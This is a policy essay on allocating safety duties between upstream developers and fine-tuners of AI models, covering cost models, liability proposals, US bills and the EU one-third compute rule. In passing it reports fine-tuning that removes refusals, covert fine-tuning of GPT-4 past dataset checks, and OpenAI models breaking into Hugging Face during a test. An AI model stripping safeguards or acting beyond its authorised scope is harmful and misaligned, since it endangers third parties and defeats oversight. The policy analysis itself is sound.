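The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Scholars of law and economics, following Guido Calabresi's work around 1970, argue that the law should normally make that party responsible, because society then pays as little as possible for the same safety. When the parties can't prevent equal amounts of harm, the comparison has to include the harm that remains. The duty then belongs with the party that has the lowest total of

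c + (1 − e) × L

where c is the cost of its precautions, e is the share of the harm they prevent, and L is the expected harm if nobody does anything. Suppose L is $1,000. An upstream developer that spends $50 and prevents half the harm leaves a total of $550. A fine-tuner that spends $200 and prevents 90% of it leaves a total of $300, so the more expensive precaution is the better one.

Knowledge matters as well as cost. Nobody can guard against a harm they can't foresee, which is a reason to give the duty to whoever has the relevant knowledge. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the free web-publishing software Drupal, bases responsibility mainly on control. On this view, the Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website that runs on its software, because the site's owner controls the content. But the project does control how it handles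 security flaws. It keeps a flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes a warning and tells site owners to upgrade. If an upstream developer discovered that a common type of fine-tuning removes its model's refusals, it could warn fine-tuners in much the same way.

| Test | Upstream developer | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One safeguard can reach every derivative, but fine-tuning may remove it | Pays again for every version, but can repair the damage that actually occurred |
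| Knowledge | Knows the original training, the refusal policy and the earlier test results | Knows the new training data and often the customers and the intended use |
| Control | Decides how to train the model and how to release it | Decides what to train on and whether to publish; controls tools, data access and human checks only if it also runs the product |

The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its control once it publishes the parameters, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

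The tests can give different results. Suppose training on support conversations makes the startup's model stop refusing harmful requests. An upstream safeguard might have prevented this more cheaply, but the startup chose the training data, and neither party may have known enough to foresee the problem. Williams and colleagues point out that upstream developers can't predict every modification.

Buytaert would divide the duties, as driving law does. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. This seems fair, but it doesn't settle how much each party should spend on safety. Control is also of little use without knowledge. The hobbyist has complete control over her training data but may not know that role-playing conversations can weaken refusals.

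### One upstream fix or 10,000 repairs

Imagine an open-weight model with 10,000 derivatives. The prices below are the startup's, and the other figures are assumptions:

- Fine-tuning weakens refusals in 6,000 of the derivatives, about the same proportion as in Cao and colleagues' experiments.
- Testing a derivative costs $187, made up of $37 for 3,000 prompts and three hours of work at $50 an hour.
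- Repairing one costs $198, made up of $11 for extra training and a second test.
- An upstream safeguard costs $500,000, enough to pay two or three researchers and their computing bills for a year.
- Tests find every weakened model and repairs always work, which is generous to the fine-tuners.

| | Total cost | Unsafe derivatives left | Cost per unsafe derivative avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fine-tuner tests, and repairs if necessary | $3.06 million | 0 | $510 |
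| Upstream safeguard that always survives | $0.5 million | 0 | $83 |
| Upstream safeguard that prevents half the failures, with no testing | $0.5 million | 3,000 | $167 |
| The same safeguard, and every fine-tuner tests | $2.96 million | 0 | $494 |

A safeguard that always survived fine-tuning would save more than $2.5 million, but no existing safeguard is that reliable. If a safeguard prevented only half the failures and every fine-tuner still tested, almost all of that saving would disappear. Testing would cost the same because nobody can tell in advance which failures the safeguard will prevent.

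The partial safeguard looks much better if many fine-tuners never test. It still prevents 3,000 failures, and a duty to test and repair would match that only if half of all fine-tuners obeyed it. Even a safeguard that prevented only a quarter of the failures would cost $333 per failure prevented, less than separate repairs. But if the model has fewer than about 3,300 derivatives, a safeguard that prevents half the failures costs more per failure prevented than separate repairs.

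Dealing with the remaining 3,000 failures would cost $821 per failure, because fine-tuners would have to test all 10,000 derivatives to find them. Testing only the widely used derivatives would cost far less, because there are few of them.

The cost comparison instead favors fine-tuners when the harm depends on how the model is used. Suppose a customer-service assistant might disclose an order to the wrong person. Someone at the startup could write test prompts for this in an afternoon, at a cost of about $200. An employee of the upstream developer would first have to learn how the shop verifies its customers. If that took two days for each derivative, covering all 10,000 would cost $8 million, compared with $2 million if the fine-tuners wrote their own tests. The developer of an open-weight model may not know that the derivative exists.

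### The case for safety at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general case for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that a model usually lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful, because that depends on what the user will do with the answer. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to click. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model isn't shown. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Software that scans incoming messages and blocks known malicious sites is a better defence.

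Disinformation presents a similar problem. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

They allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which a model should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also consider their argument weaker for accidents than for misuse. In March 2024 they argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. That example now looks less secure because models have since become far more capable. OpenAI's reward for defeating its biology safeguards suggests that the company still sees value in refusals in this area. A reply by Cullen (2024), *AI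 Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, takes the more defensible position that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it.

Safety engineers are used to working at the point of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Regulators have experience with this approach too. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) notes that many existing regulatory tools arose from concerns about AI built for a single task.

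This is a good argument for placing duties on whoever runs a product, but not on every fine-tuner. A company that sells software to hospitals knows whether a doctor checks each summary before it enters a patient's record, and can insist on it. The hobbyist knows nothing about the people who download her adapter. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves would begin by requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, citing the least-cost avoider principle. They also believe that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful use, because developers profit from beneficial use.

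### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues assume that governments will regulate upstream developers in some way, and consider what to do about the risks that modification adds. They compare three options, which a government could combine.

A government could regulate fine-tuners directly. A regulator could then act against the person who made a model dangerous, and well-meaning fine-tuners would know what the law required of them. But the law would cover thousands of varied and often small developers. Some would give up because of the cost, and others would ignore the rules because they thought nobody would check. Specialised work, such as safety cases, might get worse as more people without the expertise had to produce it. Direct regulation would also miss damage that fine-tuners couldn't detect, or couldn't repair without better access to the model.

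The second option is to make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification. They could check customers' identities, monitor or restrict fine-tuning, and explain in their licences which changes are likely to be dangerous. They could also leave a margin in their safety cases for fine-tuning that makes the model more capable. Many companies already do some of this, so a law would mainly bring the others up to the same standard.

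Under upstream rules, a regulator could not act directly against a fine-tuner. A developer might also evade a ban on training with certain data by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. Overcautious developers could forbid all modification or keep customers' conversations for long periods as proof of monitoring. Many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models, and they can fail for closed ones. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to act on harmful instructions, despite checks on the dataset and the model's inputs and outputs.

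Finally, a government could avoid new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance or on tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. Guidance is a cheap way to test a future rule, and tort law can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw. However, many small fine-tuners lack the resources to follow guidance, and victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm.

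Williams and colleagues expect upstream rules to be necessary because upstream developers generally have the money and skill to take effective measures. They would extend duties to a fine-tuner only if the modification has raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and the duty would meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what upstream duties achieve. For now, they recommend guidance for both groups and a requirement that upstream developers consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, while governments investigate whether modified models are causing harm.

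The example of a model with 10,000 derivatives supports starting safety work upstream, at least for popular models. The plan's weakness is that it delays downstream rules until there is evidence of harm. That evidence may never appear, even if the rules are needed, because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification.

### Lessons from aircraft, medicines and chemicals

Aviation law places duties on both the original manufacturer and the modifier. An aircraft needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety regulations. A company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets needs a supplemental type certificate and has to test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft. Minor changes face lighter requirements, while a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may require a new type certificate.

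Makers of generic medicines have to show that their product is equivalent to the original, for example in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuner could similarly show that a modified model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. This might be affordable. Kaur's test, which distinguishes a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, would cost about $74 to judge at a cent per prompt, though a fine-tuner might struggle to find enough distinct prompts.

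European and British regulators also sort changes to approved medicines by risk. A company only has to notify them of a minor change, but needs permission for a major one. Fine-tuning is harder to sort in advance because a handful of examples can break a model's safeguards, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A regulator that classified modifications by size would treat some of the most damaging ones as minor.

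The chemical and food industries put more of the burden on suppliers:

- **Checking buyers:** EU law requires sellers of certain chemicals that people can turn into explosives, such as ammonium nitrate, to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose. They must also report suspicious purchases.
- **Giving instructions:** American manufacturers of food additives must tell food producers how to use them within safe limits.
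- **Keeping records:** EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and which businesses bought it from them.

A fine-tuning service could check its customers in this way, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who has the file can copy it for someone else. Instructions are easier to carry over, for example as recommended training settings. Records would help when a fine-tuner starts from a model that several strangers have already modified, as long as each of them kept records.

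### How rules for fine-tuners alone could backfire

All three tests are ways to identify the party best placed to act, assuming the others' behaviour stays the same. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when the others change their behaviour in response. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research in July 2026.

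Their model is a game between an upstream developer and a fine-tuner. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The developer then builds a model with safety level β₀, and the fine-tuner raises it to a final level, β₁. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share. If either player refuses to take part, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters. With the price of safety and the cost factors all set to 1, and the revenue split evenly, the profits are:

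- developer: ½β₁ − β₀²
- fine-tuner: ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Cost rises with the square of effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Without regulation, each player adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore contributes 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.50.

Suppose the law requires the fine-tuner's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already achieves. The developer can then leave all the work to the fine-tuner, which receives 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.49², or 0.240, so it makes a tiny profit and takes part. The developer earns 0.245, up from 0.188, and the product is less safe than before. The table shows the results of Laufer and colleagues' formulas for this rule and two stricter ones.

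| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Fine-tuner must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and fine-tuner 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule does more damage. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. A strict rule for the fine-tuner alone does make the product safer, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the fine-tuner in business and takes all the profit.

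Rules for both players produce the same safety and leave both better off than no rules. Without a law, each holds back because the other would get half the benefit of any extra effort, and neither can trust the other's promise to do more, which a law makes credible.

Laufer and colleagues also analyse a version in which the players invest in both performance and safety. They prove that at least one weak rule for fine-tuners will backfire whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both players would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires. The headline of Yildirim's article for Gizmodo, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026), is therefore too broad.

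### How well the model fits fine-tuning

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. If the law requires only that company to prove its product is safe, the model's developer may do less safety work, even though the company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the original model. Laufer stresses that the research doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Whether a real developer would behave this way depends on several assumptions.

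In the model, a fine-tuner can add safety but never remove it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can degrade safety, and leave this for later work. If fine-tuning destroyed half of the developer's contribution, the developer would contribute less even without a rule, so it would have less to withdraw. In the example above, the largest possible fall in safety would shrink from 25% to 10%.

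The formal results are also limited to one developer and one fine-tuner, with no competitors. In practice, a fine-tuner could switch to a rival's model if the safeguards got worse. Many upstream developers also sell their models directly to the public, and weaker safeguards would damage that business. Both pressures make it riskier for a developer to cut back on safety.

Whether fine-tuners obey the law also matters. The developer in the model can cut its own safety effort because strict penalties guarantee that the fine-tuner will make up the difference. If many fine-tuners ignored the law, a developer that cut its effort would end up with a share of the revenue from unsafe products, so it would be less tempted to do so. However, a law that many people ignore does little good either.

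Of the economic model's assumptions, shared revenue fits small fine-tuners worst. The startup and the hobbyist can download an open-weight model for free, so its developer earns nothing from their products. In the economic model, a developer with no share of the revenue contributes nothing to safety even without regulation, so a weak rule for fine-tuners can't reduce its contribution. Real developers do train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, so they must have other reasons, such as protecting their reputation or selling related services. A rule for fine-tuners wouldn't obviously weaken those reasons.

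A safety rule for the developer has a different effect when the developer gets no share of the revenue. Meeting any required level of safety then costs money and brings in nothing, so the developer in the model refuses to take part, and the fine-tuner has nothing to build on.

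## Would strict upstream duties end the release of open models?

Only the strictest duties would probably end the release of open models. A developer can test how its model responds to fine-tuning, add reasonable safeguards and still publish the parameters. But if it had to pay for any harm caused by other people's modified copies, it would have good reason to keep the model private. Small fine-tuners would then lose access to the newest models they could afford to build on.

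### Why a developer might stop publishing

The developer of an open-weight model can't control or recall the copies, and existing safeguards don't reliably survive fine-tuning, so extra care only partly reduces the risk. The only dependable way to avoid liability for derivatives is to keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

If a developer withholds a model to avoid liability, the public could lose far more than the developer saves. Suppose a developer gains $5 million from publishing a model, through its reputation and related sales, while fine-tuners and their customers gain $200 million. The model has 100,000 derivatives, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 billion. The expected harm is 100,000 × 0.0000001 × $1 billion, or $10 million, so publishing the model leaves society $195 million better off. But a developer that had to pay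 for the harm would expect to lose $5 million, so it would not publish.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the other figures stayed the same, a liable developer would withhold the model if the chance per derivative exceeded one in 20 million. Society would be better off without the model only if the chance exceeded about one in 490,000. Liability therefore prevents a release that would do more good than harm if the chance is between those two values, and one that should not happen if the chance is higher. People who disagree about liability may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous open models are.

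Critics raised similar objections to earlier American bills. In 2024, the magazine Reason warned that California's SB 1047 would make developers liable for harmful modifications without telling them which safeguards would protect them from liability. Developers would therefore probably keep their models closed, it argued. Martin Ebers criticised New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, for concentrating liability on upstream developers despite their limited ability to predict and reduce downstream risks. He wanted lawmakers either to divide duties across the whole supply chain or to wait until the risks were clearer.

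Small fine-tuners would still have some open models to work with. Slater (2026) notes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open-source licences generally give lasting permission to everyone who has already downloaded the software. Open-weight models under similar licences would remain available, though they would become outdated. Fine-tuners could also use foreign models such as Qwen. An American court would struggle to make its Chinese developer, Alibaba, pay for harm. American duties might therefore harm fine-tuners less than the objection suggests, but they might also protect the public less than their supporters hope.

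### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute became public in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's response as a push to stop Washington from restricting open-weight models.

That response was Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Slater reports that more than 250 organisations had signed it by September. The list of signatories that Microsoft published in August includes Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, but not Anthropic.

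The signatories argue that open-weight models let startups and universities use advanced AI cheaply, prevent dependence on one supplier, and let outsiders find and fix weaknesses. They accept that a developer loses control of the parameters after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions".

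The letter opposes bans and doesn't mention liability. Its signatories also praise red-teaming and rigorous evaluation, so the letter is poor evidence that they would stop publishing models if they had to test them first. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with another part of their case, because if modified versions are hard to trace, few harms from them will ever be demonstrated.

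Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead supports restricting chip sales to China, stopping companies from copying closed models' abilities on an industrial scale, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

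Amodei disputes the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to prepare.

The statement doesn't propose testing models after fine-tuning or specify what should happen to a model that fails. If a model had to remain safe after any modification, probably no current open-weight model would pass, and the test would amount to a ban on open release. Almost any model could still be released if the developer only had to measure and report the danger.

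Critics have attacked Anthropic from both directions:

- Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, accuses the company of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good.
- The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic's case on China concerns American policy more than safety. It also points to a July incident in which OpenAI's own models, during an internal cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face. The incident didn't involve open weights.
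- The Next Web compares the letter with Anthropic's own complaint in June, when an American export-control order led it to switch off two models worldwide. Anthropic objected that other companies' models already offered the same capability. On The Next Web's reading, both arguments hold that restrictions take a capability away only from people who obey the rules.
- Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls a draft law that the company circulated in October too weak, and argues that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent.

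The OpenAI incident is a good reason to test closed models as well, which Amodei also proposes, but it doesn't make open ones safer. The comparison with June is also limited, because Anthropic could switch its models off, but nobody can switch off a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded.

Some critics of open release want the government to examine open models before publication. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. An examiner can remove a model's safeguards before testing it and measure what an attacker could do. The article therefore rejects the common view that such examinations are pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards.

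### The SAFE AI Act draft

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed one of the strictest federal AI bills so far, the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Under the bill, states could adopt stronger rules.

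*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft, under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

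The liability rule would come close to the objectors' worst case if "their models" included every copy that someone else had fine-tuned. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account mentions fine-tuned copies, so neither supports a claim that developers would be liable for all derivatives. The word "unintended" seems to cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where a model does something its operator didn't ask for. It fits less well when a criminal fine-tunes a model to attack people, because the criminal intends the result. The startup's assistant is a harder case because, if fine-tuning accidentally made it disclose a customer's address, either the startup or the upstream developer might count as the developer, depending on the bill's definitions.

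The sponsors are still asking for comments, so they could settle the question in the text, for example by making the upstream developer liable only for the version it released.

The power to block a release would affect open-weight models more than closed ones. A company can withdraw a closed model after an emergency order, but it can't retrieve weights it has already published. Regulators would have to decide on open models before release, with less evidence, and might therefore be more cautious about them.

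### Four duties in order of severity

The four upstream duties below are listed from mildest to most severe. They differ mainly in how much responsibility the developer bears for other people's behaviour, though people often argue about them as if they were a single duty.

| Duty | What the developer must do before release | What it answers for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under fine-tuning | Fine-tune the model on ordinary and harmful data and report the results | The quality and honesty of its tests |
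| Reasonable safeguards | Add protections whose benefits justify their cost | Whether its choices were reasonable at the time |
| Delay above a capability level | Withhold the parameters until the model meets a set condition | Whether it published too early |
| Unlimited liability for derivatives | Nothing in particular | All harm that any derivative causes |

The objection fails against a duty to test, because the developer can finish the work before release and the cost doesn't grow with the number of derivatives. The 60 trial runs estimated earlier would cost about $8,200. O'Brien and colleagues' figures imply that training a model of similar size (7 billion parameters) from scratch costs more than $2 million, so the tests would add less than half a percent. Tests for biological or cyber misuse would cost more because they need specialists. But OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss and still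 published it, which is direct evidence that a developer with enough money can do both.

A duty to add reasonable safeguards is also compatible with open release, if "reasonable" means what a careful developer could have done at the time. Such a developer might filter dangerous material from its training data, choose a safeguard that reduces accidental damage and recommend training settings that preserve refusals. If a court treated every safeguard that later failed as unreasonable, no developer could be confident of complying. Reason's complaint about SB 1047 applies here, because a vague standard can discourage release almost as much as a strict one. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of accepted methods and updating it as research improves.

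Slater describes how California lawmakers adapted a duty to open development. The state's Digital Age Assurance Act required operating systems to collect users' ages, which volunteer projects without user accounts could hardly do. Legislators revised the law to exclude providers whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software. Slater concludes that duties should follow a developer's actual knowledge and control, without exempting open projects from all regulation. The comparison with open models is limited, because Apple can still collect ages on its own devices, but no company can control how an attacker uses a model on the attacker's own computer.

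Delaying release above a capability level would stop some open releases, as intended. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graduated version, in which developers share more capable models once they have demonstrated safety and withhold them when there is a credible threat of misuse. Federal bills already contain the necessary powers. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers challenge a restriction at a hearing where the government must justify it, according to a summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) combines a power to block models with a duty of care.

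How much a delay would hurt small fine-tuners depends on the capability level at which lawmakers apply the rule. A rule limited to the most dangerous capabilities would probably not cover the small models that hobbyists, university groups and startups use today. But small models are improving, so a fixed level could eventually include them.

The condition for ending the delay matters as much as the level. If a developer had to wait for safeguards that no attacker could remove, the delay might never end. A better condition would be evidence that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, or that defences against the new danger are in place. If an equally capable Chinese model is already public, holding back an American one achieves little. Amodei acknowledges this problem and argues that testing would have to be global to work.

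The objection is strongest against unlimited liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that a state could adopt, comes close to imposing it. A developer that published a model's parameters would have to pay for "reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any derivative within five years, even if it had taken every precaution. The bill sets no limit on compensation. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

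The Future of Life Institute relies on an old legal principle that someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity should pay for the harm even without fault. One reason for the principle is that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Opponents of liability conclude from the same fact that developers would stop publishing. The institute and its opponents can both be right. The institute's summary of the bill (2026) argues that liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That incentive works well for a closed model, which the developer can monitor and correct. The developer of an open model has far fewer ways to respond, and the most reliable is to withhold the model.

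The limit to foreseeable harm may protect developers less than it seems to. Developers know that people remove refusals from open models, so a court might consider almost any misuse of a derivative foreseeable.

Even this bill wouldn't necessarily deprive small fine-tuners of the models they use. It covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, and only models capable of catastrophic harm. It also exempts universities, hosting companies and independent fine-tuners below that threshold from its liability, though other laws would still apply to them. Developers would have the most reason to withhold their largest models, but they might also withhold some smaller ones if they weren't sure what those models could do after fine-tuning.

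Lawmakers could keep much of the incentive with a narrower rule that makes a developer liable for harm from derivatives only if it skipped the required tests, concealed the results or left out reasonable safeguards. A developer that met these requirements could then publish its model without risking bankruptcy over someone else's fine-tuning.

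## Which fine-tuners should owe duties, and how can a law pick them out?

A law on fine-tuning should reach people who weaken the safety of models that others rely on. Most existing laws instead pick out developers by their revenue or the computing power they used. Both criteria are easy to write into a statute, but neither measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The startup, with revenue of €600,000, could break its model's refusals with a few dollars of computing.

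A trigger is the condition that brings a developer under a legal duty. It has to work in practice as well as aim at the right people. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the online archive AGORA, requires the department to consider, among other factors, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

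### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

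Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's briefing, points out that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after someone other than its original developer fine-tunes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill this gap. Under them, a fine-tuner becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change.

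Some fine-tuners don't know the original figure and can't estimate it. For them, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

- **Original model with systemic risk:** a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- **Any other general-purpose model:** a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP.

An earlier draft was stricter. Its one-third figure was roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the lower figure above, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

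A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the fine-tuner releases the result under a free and open-source licence and earns nothing from it, most of the documentation duties no longer apply, but the copyright policy and data summary are still required. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the fine-tuner takes on the full safety duties and has to notify the Commission within two weeks.

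The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, notes that the Commission will assess each change case by case, so a smaller modification could still count as significant. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. But its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

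### How far ordinary fine-tuning is from the line

The Commission accepts a common estimate of training compute for large language models:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Two produce the model's prediction, and four calculate how to correct the parameters. LoRA skips part of that calculation, so it needs somewhat fewer operations.

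Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a fine-tuner then trains it on 10 million more. The last row of the table is based on the 1,600 examples that Cao and colleagues used to weaken refusals, assuming 764 tokens per example and a single training pass.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| EU trigger (one third) | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
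| Fixed figure if the original compute is unknown | 690 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fine-tuning on 1,600 examples | 1.2 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ |

The trigger is 500,000 times the compute for the 10 million tokens and about four million times the compute for the 1,600 examples. Fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so the rule amounts to a comparison of token counts. This fine-tuner would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the trigger.

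Cost also keeps small teams below the trigger. The Commission assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, fine-tuning on the 10 million tokens takes about 16 minutes on one H100 and costs $2 at Amazon's list price. Reaching the trigger would take 135,000 H100-hours and cost about $930,000.

Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover fine-tuning on 1,600 examples would bring in almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including people who do no damage. A compute threshold also can't separate fine-tuning on everyday instructions, which usually weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, from fine-tuning on medical exam questions, which mostly didn't.

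The one-third rule makes more sense as a way to decide when a modified model needs its own paperwork, which is its actual purpose. According to the Commission's summary, the high threshold spares most fine-tuners. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may reach the threshold today, and describes it as forward-looking. But the rule leaves nobody clearly responsible for checking whether an ordinary modified model still refuses harmful requests.

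### Who can measure compute, and who escapes

A fine-tuner can usually work out its compute from the formula or from the hours it rented, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Testing and red-teaming don't count towards the total, so running more tests doesn't bring a fine-tuner closer to the threshold.

Outsiders have a harder time verifying how much compute a developer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking whether developers report their compute accurately or disclose every training run. This hardly matters for hobbyists, because an evening of training on one graphics card is obviously far smaller than a trillion-token run.

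A compute trigger can catch fine-tuners who make a model no more dangerous. A public laboratory, for example, might cross the threshold by training a small model on trillions of tokens of Thai text. The trigger also misses people who make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it compares places a duty on inference, the computing a model does while answering. It also cites research on ways to reach leading capabilities below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and giving a model more computing time for each answer.

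### How American laws count fine-tuning

American lawmakers have focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as it took to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the example. None of the measures below would cover a fine-tuned copy of that model. The difficult case is a small team that modifies a very large open-weight model.

By the same formula, training an open-weight model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take only 6 × 10¹⁹, or about 34 hours of H100 time costing $232, although the team would have to rent many H100s at once to hold the model. Whether the team becomes a regulated developer depends on whether the law also counts the original developer's operations toward the team's total.

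California's SB 1047 avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuners. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. No small team could have come near that threshold. The original developer's duties would have extended to models fine-tuned below it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that it focused on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

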